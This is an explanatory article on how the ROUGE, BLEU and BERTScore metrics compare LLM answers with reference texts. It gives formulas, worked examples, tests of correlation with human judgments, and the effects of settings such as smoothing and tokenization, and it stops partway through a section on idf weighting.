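# ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore as measures of open-ended LLM answers

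## What do these metrics compare, and how did they come to be used on LLM answers?

ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore are automatic metrics that compare a machine-written text with one or more reference texts written by people. The more similar the texts are, the higher the score. Researchers designed BLEU (2002) for machine translation, ROUGE (2004) for summaries and BERTScore (2020) mainly for translations and image captions. Many now also use them to grade the long, free-form answers of large language models (LLMs).

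A user of the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" asked, "How do Jellyfish function without brains or nervous systems?" Another user replied in 327 words, beginning "Jellyfish may not have a brain, but they have a rough nervous system". In *ELI5*, Fan, Jernite and colleagues (2019) used this reply as the reference answer, a text that someone has accepted in advance as a good answer. One of the models they trained began its reply "Jellyfish don't have brains. Jellyfish have a nervous system." This reply is the candidate answer, the text being scored. ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore compare only these two texts. They don't use the question or any source of facts about jellyfish.

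The first step is to split both texts into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If we use whole words as tokens and ignore capitals and punctuation, the opening of the reference has 13 tokens and the opening of the candidate has 9. Six of the candidate's tokens match tokens in the reference: "jellyfish" (counted once, because it appears only once in the reference), "have" twice, "a", "nervous" and "system". "Brains" doesn't match, because the reference has "brain".

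- Precision is the share of the candidate found in the reference: 6/9, or 0.67.
- Recall is the share of the reference found in the candidate: 6/13, or 0.46.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall): here 0.55.

The same count works for n-grams, runs of n consecutive tokens. Of the candidate's eight two-word runs, only "have a" and "nervous system" occur in the reference, so precision falls to 0.25. Matching longer n-grams requires the same words in the same order.

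ROUGE and BLEU are overlap metrics, which combine counts like these into a score. BERTScore is an embedding metric. It uses a language model to assign each token a vector, a list of numbers that reflects how the token is used in its context, and compares the vectors, so "brains" can earn credit against "brain". Both kinds of metric assume that the more similar the output is to the human text, the better it is, as Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) explain in their review of such metrics, *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*.

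### Why researchers wanted automatic scores

The assumption comes from machine translation. Developers of translation systems change them daily and need to know which changes help, but a round of human grading could take weeks or months and could not be reused for the next version. *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002), short for "bilingual evaluation understudy", proposed a cheap substitute for human grading when developers need quick or frequent results. It assumed that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one, so a computer could do the grading if it had a set of good human translations and a numerical measure of closeness.

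BLEU's designers knew that a sentence has many good translations, and they dealt with this in two ways. BLEU accepts several references at once, so a candidate can match the wording of any of them. It is also only meant to agree with human judgments on average over a whole test set. In their example, a system writes "East Asian economy" where every reference has "economy of East Asia". The system loses points unfairly on that sentence, but other systems lose points unfairly on other sentences, so the errors should roughly cancel in the total scores.

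Summarization had the same bottleneck: Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, estimated that even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of the Document Understanding Conference, a yearly contest for summarization systems, would take over 3,000 hours of human effort. Papineni and colleagues had already suggested adapting BLEU to summaries. ROUGE (the "RO" stands for "recall-oriented") follows their approach but starts from how much of the human summary the candidate recovers, rather than from precision as BLEU does.

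### From translations to open questions

In translation, the source sentence determines almost everything a good output should contain, so good outputs differ mostly in wording. A summary leaves more choice, but the source document still limits its content. An open question limits content much less. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) defines a long-form question as one with a single, well-defined information need that takes several sentences of explanation, reasoning or description to meet. Two people can meet that need with different facts. Another system in the ELI5 study answered the jellyfish question by describing a nerve net, "a loose ring of neurons" around the animal's bell. This is a sensible detail to include, but the quoted phrase shares only the word "a" with the opening of the reference.

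More references would help, as they do in translation, but question-answering datasets often supply just one. The number of references also changes the score. Papineni and colleagues found that the same human translator had a BLEU score of 0.35 against four references and 0.26 against two.

This problem with overlap metrics arose on a large scale with ELI5. Fan and colleagues collected 272,000 questions from the forum, with answers averaging 130 words, for a task they called long-form question answering, in which a model answers in one or more paragraphs instead of a word or phrase. They scored their models by ROUGE F1, using only the answer with the most votes as the reference for each question, although 63% of the questions had at least one other answer that passed their threshold for validity. They acknowledged the diversity of possible answers but kept ROUGE because its average over the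 whole test set was still useful for ranking related models. To narrow the range of possible answers, they also tried giving a model the first 80% of the reference answer and using ROUGE to score only its attempt at the rest.

Later work adopted the metric more readily than the caveats. Petroni, Piktus and colleagues (2020) included ELI5 in *KILT*, a benchmark of eleven datasets tied to Wikipedia. They kept the customary measure for each dataset, which for ELI5 was ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE that rewards shared words appearing in the same order. A second score, KILT-RL, counted the ROUGE-L points only if the system had also found the right Wikipedia page. They withheld the test answers and opened a public leaderboard where anyone could upload a system's output for scoring, so a research team could now claim the best long-form answers in the field without having anyone read them.

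Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, reached the top of that leaderboard with a ROUGE-L of about 23 out of 100, against 20.6 for the best earlier entry. They also argued that ROUGE-L was not a reliable measure of the task, because possible answers are much less constrained than in translation or summarization.

The metrics are still widely used. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on text generation, published at four academic conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 95% of the papers used automatic metrics. BLEU remained the most common of these for dialogue, and newer metrics that try to capture meaning usually appeared alongside BLEU and ROUGE instead of replacing them. Yang and colleagues call this "metric inertia" and attribute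 it partly to datasets that supply a single reference, which make overlap scores the easiest to compute. The main new method is the LLM judge, a language model instructed to grade or compare answers. Under 1% of papers used one before 2023, but 46% did in 2025, slightly more than used human evaluation. The survey covers academic papers, so it doesn't show how AI companies evaluate answers internally.

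*An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (Xian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports that most studies of long-form question answering still rely on ROUGE and on exact match, which checks whether a given short answer appears in the text. Such metrics are now also used on new kinds of LLM output. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) lists BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore among the usual ways to evaluate peer reviews written by LLMs, with human reviews of the same paper as the references. It includes textual similarity in its own tests, but argues that a reviewing system should be judged on whether it finds errors.

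### How researchers test a metric

Because a metric stands in for human graders, researchers usually test it by having people rate a set of texts, scoring the same texts with the metric, and measuring how closely the two sets of scores agree. Three correlation coefficients are common for this, all running from −1 (opposite) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect agreement).

Pearson's r measures how close a plot of metric scores x against human ratings y comes to a straight line: r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²), where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. Spearman's ρ is the same calculation on ranks instead of raw values, so only the order matters. Kendall's τ is the number of item pairs that the metric and people put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs (ties need a correction). Pairwise agreement, a simpler measure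 related to τ, is the percentage of pairs in which the metric and people rate the same item higher.

Fan and colleagues tested four main kinds of model on ELI5. By ROUGE-1, which counts single shared words, their multi-task model came first (28.9), followed by a standard sequence-to-sequence model (28.3), a language model (26.4) and an extractive model, which copies sentences from web pages (23.5). Crowdworkers who compared the answers two at a time also ranked the multi-task model first, but they put the extractive model second, followed by the sequence-to-sequence model and the language model. The two rankings agree on four of the six pairs of models (67%), so τ = (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33; ρ is 0.4. Both disagreements involve the extractive model, and Fan and colleagues warn that ROUGE "cannot rate an abstractive system against an extractive one" (an abstractive system composes its own sentences).

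That calculation compares whole systems. System-level agreement is about whether a metric ranks systems as people do, after averaging each system's scores over all the questions. Answer-level agreement is about whether it ranks single answers as people do. The two can come apart completely, as in this invented case with two systems and three questions, where people rate answers from 1 to 5 and the metric runs from 0 to 100:

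| Question | System A: people | System A: metric | System B: people | System B: metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20 | 3 | 22 |
| 2 | 4 | 25 | 2 | 27 |
| 3 | 3 | 60 | 1 | 41 |
| Average | 4 | 35 | 2 | 30 |

The metric's averages correctly rank system A above system B, but the metric is nearly useless for judging single answers. People prefer A's answer on all three questions, yet the metric scores B's higher on two of them, so A's higher average comes entirely from question 3. Within each system, the metric ranks the answers in the reverse of people's order, and the best of the six answers gets the lowest score. Pearson's r over the six answers is −0.40.

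Such a metric might be adequate for choosing between two systems, but not for judging whether a particular answer is good or for filtering out bad ones. Even when comparing systems, the averaging that Papineni and colleagues relied on removes only errors that affect all systems equally. If a metric regularly underrates one style of answer, as ROUGE seems to have done with the extractive model, a larger test set will not correct that bias.

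"Answer-level" correlation can also be calculated in several ways. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three: pooling all the answers to compute a single correlation, computing one per question across systems and averaging them, or computing one per system across questions and averaging those. System-level correlation is a fourth option, and combining the four options with the three coefficients gives twelve ways to test a metric. The paper applied all twelve to 32 metrics on the same set of summaries. No two produced the same ranking of the metrics, and how the scores were grouped made more difference than the choice of coefficient. A claim that a metric "correlates with human judgment" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the level. *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (Shimorina, 2018) reports that machine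 translation studies commonly find good correlation for systems and much weaker correlation for sentences.

BLEU and ROUGE were first validated on systems' average scores. Papineni and colleagues compared five systems, counting three commercial translation programs and two human translators, on Chinese news stories. BLEU's correlation with the average human ratings was 0.99 for judges who read only English and 0.96 for judges who also read Chinese. These correlations are high, but each rests on five points, and the gap between the programs and the humans was large. Lin tested ROUGE on more systems, and the results varied more. On the 2002 contest's summaries of single documents, the correlation between systems' average ROUGE scores and their average human scores for content reached 0.99. On 100-word summaries of several documents at once, the correlation for ROUGE-L was only about 0.5 to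 0.65. According to Oliva and colleagues' comparison of first validations, BERTScore's developers tested single segments as well as systems, but on translation, captions and paraphrases. None of the three metrics was first validated on paragraph-length answers to open questions.

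## How do ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L and BLEU-4 turn shared words into a score?

ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L and BLEU-4 begin by matching words between a candidate answer and a reference answer. They differ in how much word order matters and in what they divide the matches by. In an invented example, someone asks who can safely take a certain medicine, and the reference answer is "the medicine is safe for most adults but not for young infants".

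- The false candidate swaps the two groups of patients: "the medicine is safe for young infants but not for most adults".
- The true candidate gives the right advice in other words: "most grown people can take it safely though babies should not".

The reference and the false candidate have 12 words each, and the true candidate has 11. The scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, are:

| Score | False candidate | True candidate |
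|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 (F1) | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| ROUGE-L (F1) | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| BLEU-4 (unsmoothed) | 0.59 | 0 |

All three metrics rank the dangerous answer far above the correct one.

### ROUGE-1: shared words in any order

ROUGE-1 counts unigrams, which are single words. For each distinct word, it takes the number of times the word occurs in the candidate or in the reference, whichever is smaller, and adds these numbers up:

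matches = Σ over words w of min(count of w in candidate, count of w in reference)

Taking the smaller count means that a candidate gains nothing by repeating a word more often than the reference does. Lin defined ROUGE-1 as recall, so he divided the matches by the length of the reference. Today's packages usually also give precision and F1, and F1 is the usual figure to report. It has a convenient short form:

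ROUGE-1 F1 = 2 × matches / (words in candidate + words in reference)

*A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) points out that recall alone may not penalize a text for being too long. Extra words can only add matches. With F1, they also increase the denominator, which can lower the score.

The false candidate contains the same words as the reference, including "for" twice. It has 12 matches, so its F1 is 24/24 = 1.00, the score the reference would get against itself. The true candidate matches only "most" and "not", so its precision is 2/11, its recall is 2/12 and its F1 is 4/23, or about 0.17. "Babies" does not count as a match for "infants", nor does "safely" for "safe".

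### ROUGE-L: shared words in the same order

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Other words may come in between. If the reference has m words and the candidate has n, then:

- recall R = LCS / m
- precision P = LCS / n
- F = (1 + β²) × R × P / (R + β² × P)

The number β sets the weight of recall. The common choice now is β = 1, which gives the ordinary F1. For the Document Understanding Conference, Lin made β so large that only recall counted.

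His example takes "police killed the gunman" as the reference. The candidate "police kill the gunman" shares the subsequence "police … the gunman" with the reference, three of its four words, so it scores 0.75. The candidate "the gunman kill police" uses the same words but reverses who killed whom. Its longest common subsequence with the reference is "the gunman", so it scores 0.5.

A program finds the LCS by filling in a grid. Each cell holds the length of the LCS for the words up to that row and column. Where the row's word and the column's word are the same, the cell is one more than the cell diagonally up and to the left. Otherwise it copies the larger of the cell above and the cell to the left, counting cells outside the grid as zero. The bottom right cell is the answer:

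| Reference ↓ / candidate → | the | gunman | kill | police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| police | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| killed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| the | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| gunman | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Lin concluded from this pair that ROUGE-L can work reliably on single sentences. He also noted a drawback. In another of his candidates, "the gunman police killed", ROUGE-L counts either "the gunman" or "police killed", but not both, because the reference has them in the opposite order. The table compares the three candidates on ROUGE-L and three other versions of ROUGE. ROUGE-2 counts two-word runs, and ROUGE-S counts pairs of words in the same order with any gap between them.

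| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | ROUGE-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| police kill the gunman | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| the gunman kill police | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| the gunman police killed | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 rank the last candidate highest, while ROUGE-L and ROUGE-S rank "police kill the gunman" highest. A paper that reports "ROUGE" without naming the version therefore omits a detail that can change the ranking.

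In the medicine example, the false candidate and the reference share "the medicine is safe for" and later "but not for", so their LCS is eight words long. The words for the two groups of patients don't add to it, because "most adults" comes before "but not for" in one text and after it in the other. ROUGE-L is therefore 8/12 = 0.67. The true candidate's two matches, "most" and "not", are in the same order as in the reference, so its ROUGE-L equals its ROUGE-1.

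#### Sentence level and summary level

The calculation so far is Lin's sentence-level version, which treats each text as one sequence of words. His summary-level version, for texts of several sentences, compares each reference sentence with every candidate sentence separately. A reference word counts as matched if it belongs to the LCS with at least one candidate sentence, and Lin calls the matched words the union LCS. In his example, the reference sentence is w1 w2 w3 w4 w5, and the candidate has two sentences, w1 w2 w6 w7 w8 and w1 w3 w8 w9 w5. The longest common subsequences are "w1 w2" and "w1 w3 w5". Together they contain four of the five reference words, so recall is 4/5. The candidate has ten words, so precision is 4/10.

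The two versions can give very different scores for a long answer. Suppose the reference is "The medicine is safe for adults. Infants should not take it." and the candidate has the same two sentences in the opposite order. The sentence-level version matches only the longer sentence, so it counts 6 of the 11 words and gives 0.55. The summary-level version matches both sentences and gives 1.00.

Google's *Python ROUGE Implementation*, designed to replicate the results of Lin's original program, offers both as "rougeL" and "rougeLsum". By default, rougeLsum splits text only at line breaks. If the two swapped sentences are on one line, it also gives 0.55, unless the user turns on an option that splits the text into sentences.

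LLM answers often contain lists and short paragraphs, and their line breaks can affect the summary-level score. Adding only a line break after "young infants" in the false medicine answer raises this score from 0.67 to either 0.75 or 0.83, depending on which of several equally long subsequences the program selects.

### BLEU-4: shared runs of up to four words

BLEU-4 is the standard form of BLEU. It measures precision for runs of one, two, three and four words, averages the four results, and lowers the score if the candidate is too short:

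BLEU-4 = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the precision for runs of n words, and BP is the brevity penalty.

BLEU uses clipped precision, which credits each n-gram in the candidate only as many times as it occurs in a reference. With several references, the limit is the highest count in any one of them. Papineni and colleagues illustrated the need for clipping with a candidate that repeats the word "the" seven times and one reference that reads "The cat is on the mat". Every word of the candidate occurs in the reference, so ordinary precision would be 7/7. "The" occurs twice in the reference, so clipped precision is 2/7.

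For the false medicine answer the four precisions are:

| Length of run | Matches | Precision | Runs that don't match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 12 | 1.00 | none |
| 2 | 10 of 11 | 0.91 | "infants but" |
| 3 | 6 of 10 | 0.60 | "safe for young", "young infants but", "infants but not", "not for most" |
| 4 | 2 of 9 | 0.22 | all except "the medicine is safe" and "medicine is safe for" |

The swap keeps every word and breaks only one pair of neighboring words. It mainly affects longer runs of words, because more of them cross a point where the texts differ.

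**Geometric mean.** BLEU multiplies the four precisions and takes the fourth root. Here the product is 1.00 × 0.909 × 0.60 × 0.222 = 0.121, and its fourth root is 0.59. An ordinary average would be 0.68. Papineni and colleagues chose a geometric mean because precision falls roughly exponentially as runs get longer. The large one-word precision would outweigh the small four-word precision in an ordinary average, but halving any of the four has the same effect on a geometric mean. They stopped at four words because this gave the best correlation with judges who read only English, although stopping at three or five gave comparable results.

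The score depends heavily on the longest word sequence BLEU counts. The false answer would score 0.95 if BLEU counted sequences of up to two words, and 0.82 if it counted up to three. In a similar example from the documentation of NLTK, a Python toolkit for language processing, one sentence scores 0.75, 0.62 and 0.50 as the limit rises from two words to four.

**Brevity penalty.** Precision alone would reward very short answers. Papineni and colleagues give the example of a candidate that consists only of "of the". Its one-word and two-word precisions are both perfect against their references. Recall would be the usual remedy, but it works badly when several references word the same thing differently. If the references are "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do", then "I always invariably perpetually do" recalls the most words and is the worst translation. BLEU therefore compares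 lengths instead. If c is the length of the candidate and r is the length of the reference closest to it:

- BP = 1 if c is greater than r
- BP = e^(1 − r/c) if c is equal to or less than r

The false answer is as long as the reference, so BP = e⁰ = 1 and its BLEU-4 stays at 0.59. The true answer is one word shorter, so its BP = e^(1 − 12/11) = 0.91. "Of the" has two words and its references have about 16, so its BP is e^(−7), or about 0.001. BLEU has no separate penalty for long candidates, because extra words that match nothing already lower the precisions.

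The brevity penalty makes no difference to the true answer's score. The answer's precisions for sequences of one to four words are 2/11, 0/10, 0/9 and 0/8. BLEU-4 multiplies these precisions, so a single zero makes the score zero, the same as for an answer that shares no words with the reference.

### Why BLEU was meant for a whole test set

The geometric mean is zero if any of the four precisions is zero, but Papineni and colleagues expected this to be extremely rare in a test set of reasonable size. They aimed for agreement with human judgments only over a whole test set, so BLEU adds up the matches and totals over all sentences before calculating the four precisions and a single brevity penalty, rather than averaging sentence scores.

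The two medicine answers, treated as a tiny test set, show the difference. Together they have 14 one-word matches out of 23, 10 two-word matches out of 21, 6 three-word matches out of 19 and 2 four-word matches out of 17. The brevity penalty for 23 words against 24 is 0.96, and BLEU-4 for the pair is 0.31. None of the pooled precisions is zero, so the true answer's two matching words now contribute to the score. The brevity penalty is also pooled so that a slightly short sentence does no harm if another is slightly long.

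Even a group of sentences can be too small to compare two programs reliably. Papineni and colleagues divided 500 sentences into 20 blocks of 25 and scored each block. Two of the commercial translation programs averaged 0.081 and 0.090, a difference of 0.009. Each program's scores varied much more than that between blocks, with standard deviations of 0.020 and 0.025, so a developer looking at only one block could easily have picked the wrong program. The difference was statistically significant when the two programs were compared on the same sentences across all 20 blocks.

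Current software nevertheless makes it easy to score one answer at a time. NLTK's function for a single sentence runs its function for a whole test set on a set of one. sacreBLEU, a widely used scoring program, also has a function for single sentences in *bleu.py*, but it logs a warning about very short texts if the user keeps the default settings. Under those settings, a three-word answer scores zero even if it is identical to the reference, because it contains no four-word runs. The "effective order" setting fixes this by counting only runs up to the longest length the answer can contain.

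*Computing and reporting BLEU scores* (2020), a guide for researchers, says that BLEU "is really only defined at the corpus level" and that single sentences very often score 0. Long answers probably score exactly 0 less often, because they have more chances to contain a matching four-word run. But that run may be a stock phrase such as "on the other hand", and without smoothing, that phrase alone can decide whether the answer scores above 0.

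### What smoothing does for a single answer

Smoothing replaces the zeros with small positive numbers, so that one missing match no longer wipes out the rest. Chen and Cherry (2014), in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*, compared seven ways to do it. The first three are now options in common packages, and they give these results on the medicine answers:

| Method | What it changes | True answer's precisions | True answer's BLEU-4 | False answer's BLEU-4 |
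|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | nothing | 2/11, 0/10, 0/9, 0/8 | 0 | 0.59 |
| Method 1 | replaces zero matches with 0.1 | 2/11, 0.1/10, 0.1/9, 0.1/8 | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| Method 2 | adds 1 to the matches and the total for runs of two or more words | 2/11, 1/11, 1/10, 1/9 | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| Method 3 | replaces successive zeros with 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | 2/11, 0.5/10, 0.25/9, 0.125/8 | 0.04 | 0.59 |

The true answer's score rises more than fivefold between methods 1 and 2, although neither the answer nor the reference changes. Smoothing only lets the one-word matches count, so that an answer with a few shared words scores above an answer with none. It adds no information about the answer's meaning. Method 2 also raises the false answer's score, because it adds 1 whether or not any match counts are zero.

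The other four methods are meant to provide better substitutes. Chen and Cherry were concerned that shorter translations may get inflated precisions, because their matches are divided by fewer runs, so method 4 gives shorter translations smaller substitutes. Method 5 averages the number of matches with the numbers of matches for runs one word shorter and one word longer, assuming these should be similar. Method 6 estimates the precision of longer runs from how fast precision falls between shorter ones, and method 7 combines methods 4 and 5.

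Chen and Cherry tested all seven smoothing methods on human comparisons of translated sentences from the Conference on Machine Translation. For translations into English, Kendall's τ was 0.165 without smoothing and between 0.224 and 0.236 with it. Unsmoothed BLEU therefore ordered about 58% of the pairs as people did, and the best method, Method 7, raised this to about 62%, where guessing would give 50%. For translations out of English, smoothing raised the share from about 56% to 59%. Smoothing helps, but BLEU remains a weak measure of the quality of single sentences, even in translation, the task it was made for.

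Smoothing hardly affected how well BLEU matched human rankings of whole systems. Chen and Cherry averaged each system's sentence scores, giving longer references more weight, and compared the averages with the human rankings. For translations into English, Spearman's ρ was 0.887 with every smoothing method, with no smoothing, and with ordinary pooled BLEU. So averaging single-answer scores works about as well as pooling for comparing systems, at least in translation. But the choice of smoothing still changes the score, and *Computing and reporting BLEU scores* warns that it introduces "subtle biases that may be hard to notice".

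### How settings change the number

Smoothing is only one of several settings, and most of the others affect ROUGE as well.

#### Tokenization and capitals

BLEU-4 depends on how a program handles punctuation, which the medicine example leaves out. Suppose the reference is "The medicine is safe for most adults, but not for young infants." and the false answer has a comma and a full stop in the same places. A program that splits text only at spaces treats "adults," and "adults." as different words and gives the false answer a BLEU-4 of 0.48. A program that makes each punctuation mark a separate token gives it 0.61, because "adults", "infants" and the punctuation marks now match.

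Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, measured such effects on a whole test set. He took the output of one translation system in 12 language directions and changed only the way of preparing the texts. From German to English, on BLEU's alternative scale of 0 to 100, the same translations scored:

- 31.2 with a common tokenizer that researchers ran themselves before scoring
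- 31.7 if they also split compound words, such as "rich-text"
- 33.0 with the tokenizer inside the conference's official scoring program
- 34.2 with the official program if it ignored capitals

When capitals were handled the same way, the largest difference was 1.8 points and the average was around 1 point. Post notes that many papers claim progress based on smaller gains. He also tried replacing every rare word with the same placeholder, as early translation systems did to limit their vocabulary. If a researcher accidentally does this to the references too, different rare words count as matches. These false matches raised the English-to-Finnish score from 22.2 to 25.4.

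#### Stemming and stopwords

Stemming reduces words to a common stem, so that "killed" and "kill" match. It raises the ROUGE-L of Lin's "police kill the gunman" from 0.75 to 1.00, and the ROUGE-1 of "the gunman kill police" to 1.00. In the medicine example, the Porter stemmer, a standard set of rules for English, reduces "safely" to "safe". The true answer then has three matches instead of two, and its ROUGE-1 rises from 0.17 to 0.26. Its ROUGE-L doesn't change, because "safe" comes before "most" in the reference but after it in the answer.

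Google's package makes stemming optional, and its usage examples turn it on. TorchMetrics' *ROUGE Score*, a function in another popular package, is supposed to imitate Google's but leaves stemming off by default. Someone who copies Google's example will therefore get different scores for the same answers than someone who uses the TorchMetrics defaults.

Lin's original program could also remove stopwords, very common words such as "the", before counting. Google left this option out, partly because the list of about 600 words included numbers and the names of days and months. An answer that was mostly a date could lose most of its content before scoring. Google's package can't reproduce older ROUGE scores calculated without stopwords.

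#### Number of references

Adding references raises BLEU scores for both machine and human translations. In Post's test, the same English-to-Finnish translations scored 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two. He says some well-known test sets supply four references, which has made systems seem much better at certain languages than they are.

If the medicine example had a second reference, "most adults can take it safely but young babies should not", the true answer's BLEU-4 would rise from 0 to 0.35 and its ROUGE-1 from 0.17 to 0.73. The answer itself is no better, but one reference now uses similar words. The false answer would still score higher, with its BLEU-4 unchanged at 0.59 and its ROUGE-1 at 1.00.

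When there are several references, BLEU pools their n-grams, so an answer can match the beginning of one and the end of another. Lin's procedure for ROUGE scores the answer against each reference separately and keeps the best score, which is also the default in TorchMetrics. With four references, Lin's program leaves out one at a time, takes the best score against the remaining three, and averages the four results. This makes a machine summary's score comparable with that of a human summary that is one of the references, since the human summary can only be scored against the other three.

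BLEU can rank systems in the same order with one reference per text as with several. Papineni and colleagues randomly chose one of their four reference translations for each of 40 news stories, and the order of their five systems didn't change. They concluded that a large test set with single references may be enough if the references don't all come from the same translator. They tested only translations, not answers to open questions.

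#### Packages

Post released sacreBLEU to remove most of these choices. It tokenizes ordinary text itself and can download standard test sets so that researchers never handle the references. It also prints a signature with each score so that anyone with the same texts can reproduce it. For example, "nrefs:1|case:mixed|eff:no|tok:13a|smooth:exp|version:2.0.0" means one reference, capitals kept, effective order off, the official tokenizer (called 13a), method 3 smoothing, and version 2.0.0 of the program.

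Other packages leave more to the user. NLTK takes texts already split into words, so tokenization can differ between projects. It also includes Chen and Cherry's smoothing methods, but the user has to choose one. TorchMetrics' *Sacre BLEU Score* follows sacreBLEU's behavior and uses its tokenizer, but smoothing is off by default in TorchMetrics and on in sacreBLEU. With default settings, the true medicine answer therefore gets 0 from TorchMetrics and about 4 out of 100 from sacreBLEU. The difference would usually vanish on a large test set, but it can affect a large share of the scores when answers are scored individually.

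Errors in using a scoring package can be mistaken for real results. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* warns that scores of exactly 0 or 1 are unlikely across a large dataset and often indicate an implementation error. This check is useful for average scores but not for individual BLEU scores, where zeros are normal without smoothing.

### What papers report

BLEU and ROUGE scores from two papers are comparable only if both used the same settings, and readers often can't tell whether they did. Post looked for the BLEU settings of seven well-known translation papers, and for four of them he could not determine exactly what the researchers had done. One of the four was the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs. Even the test set could be ambiguous. Two versions of the 2014 English–German set were in circulation, one with 2,737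 sentences and one with 3,004, and many researchers didn't say which they had used.

The problem persists despite tools meant to solve it. Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues surveyed how researchers use and report automatic metrics in *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024), and found missing implementation details among the significant shortcomings. Some papers do report these details. *An Empirical Analysis of Diversity in Argument Summarization* (2024) lists its full ROUGE settings and names its package, which runs Lin's original program. It cites Grusky's *Rogue Scores* (2023), a paper about errors in published ROUGE scores, as the reason.

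*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a system for automatically detecting inconsistent scores in AI evaluations generally. It collects the reported scores for each combination of model, benchmark and metric, and flags a combination if the scores differ by more than 5% of the metric's range, either between set-ups used by one organization or between organizations. It also shows which settings differed. For BLEU on a scale of 0 to 100, the threshold is 5 points, so the system would not flag the 1.8-point difference that Post traced to tokenization or the 3.2-point difference from adding a second reference. *Evaluation Cards* mentions separate thresholds for each metric as a possible extension, and BLEU would need a lower one, since papers often present differences of a point or two as progress.

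## How does BERTScore compare words that are not identical?

BERTScore calculates a number for how similar two tokens are, so it gives partial credit when two words differ but have similar uses. ROUGE and BLEU count only exact matches, so "babies" got no credit against "infants" in the medicine example. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives another example, in which the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", because the wrong sentence repeats "people like" and the right one repeats only "cars".

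### From tokens to vectors

The numbers come from an encoder, a language model that turns a text into vectors instead of writing new text. BERTScore originally used BERT, which Google released in 2018 and had trained to fill in hidden words in ordinary texts. Each of BERT's layers recalculates every token's vector using the vectors of the other tokens. BERTScore takes the vectors from one of these layers.

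Older methods gave each word a single fixed vector. BERT's vectors are contextual embeddings, which depend on the surrounding words, so "dose" has slightly different vectors in "the dose is safe" and "a dose of flu". According to *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of research on BERT, a word's vectors form a distinct cluster for each of its senses.

To compare two vectors, BERTScore uses cosine similarity, which measures how closely they point in the same direction:

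cos(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …) / (length of x × length of y)

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at a right angle and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The calculation is the same for BERTScore's vectors, which have hundreds of numbers.

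### The calculation

1. Split the reference and the candidate into tokens, and run each text through the encoder separately.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity of every reference token with every candidate token.
3. For each reference token, keep only the highest similarity. The average of these is recall.
4. For each candidate token, keep only the highest similarity. The average of these is precision.
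5. Combine the two into F1, as with ROUGE.

If the reference has m tokens with vectors xᵢ and the candidate has n tokens with vectors yⱼ, then:

- R = (1/m) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)
- P = (1/n) × Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

With several references, BERTScore scores the candidate against each one and keeps the highest score.

Suppose the reference is "dose is safe" and the candidate is "dose is dangerous". The similarities in this table are invented:

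| Reference ↓ / candidate → | dose | is | dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| dose | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| is | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| safe | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The best matches are 0.98, 0.97 and 0.85 both by row and by column, so recall, precision and F1 are all 2.80/3 = 0.933. "Dose" gets slightly less than 1 against itself because the words around it differ. If a correct candidate, "dose is harmless", had a similarity of 0.93 for its last word and the same values for the others, it would score 0.960, only 0.027 more than the dangerous answer.

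BERTScore uses "greedy" matching, which pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text, even if other tokens have already been paired with it. It has no equivalent of BLEU's clipping, so ten candidate tokens can all match one reference token. Word Mover's Distance, an alternative, optimizes the matches for all the tokens together. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of it with the same BERT model on translations from seven languages into English. Greedy matching correlated better with human ratings for six of the seven languages, and for Turkish the difference was 0.001.

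#### Giving rare words more weight

A plain average gives "is" as much influence as "safe". BERTScore can instead weight each token by its inverse document frequency (idf), which is high for words that few references contain:

idf(w) = −log(share of references that contain w)

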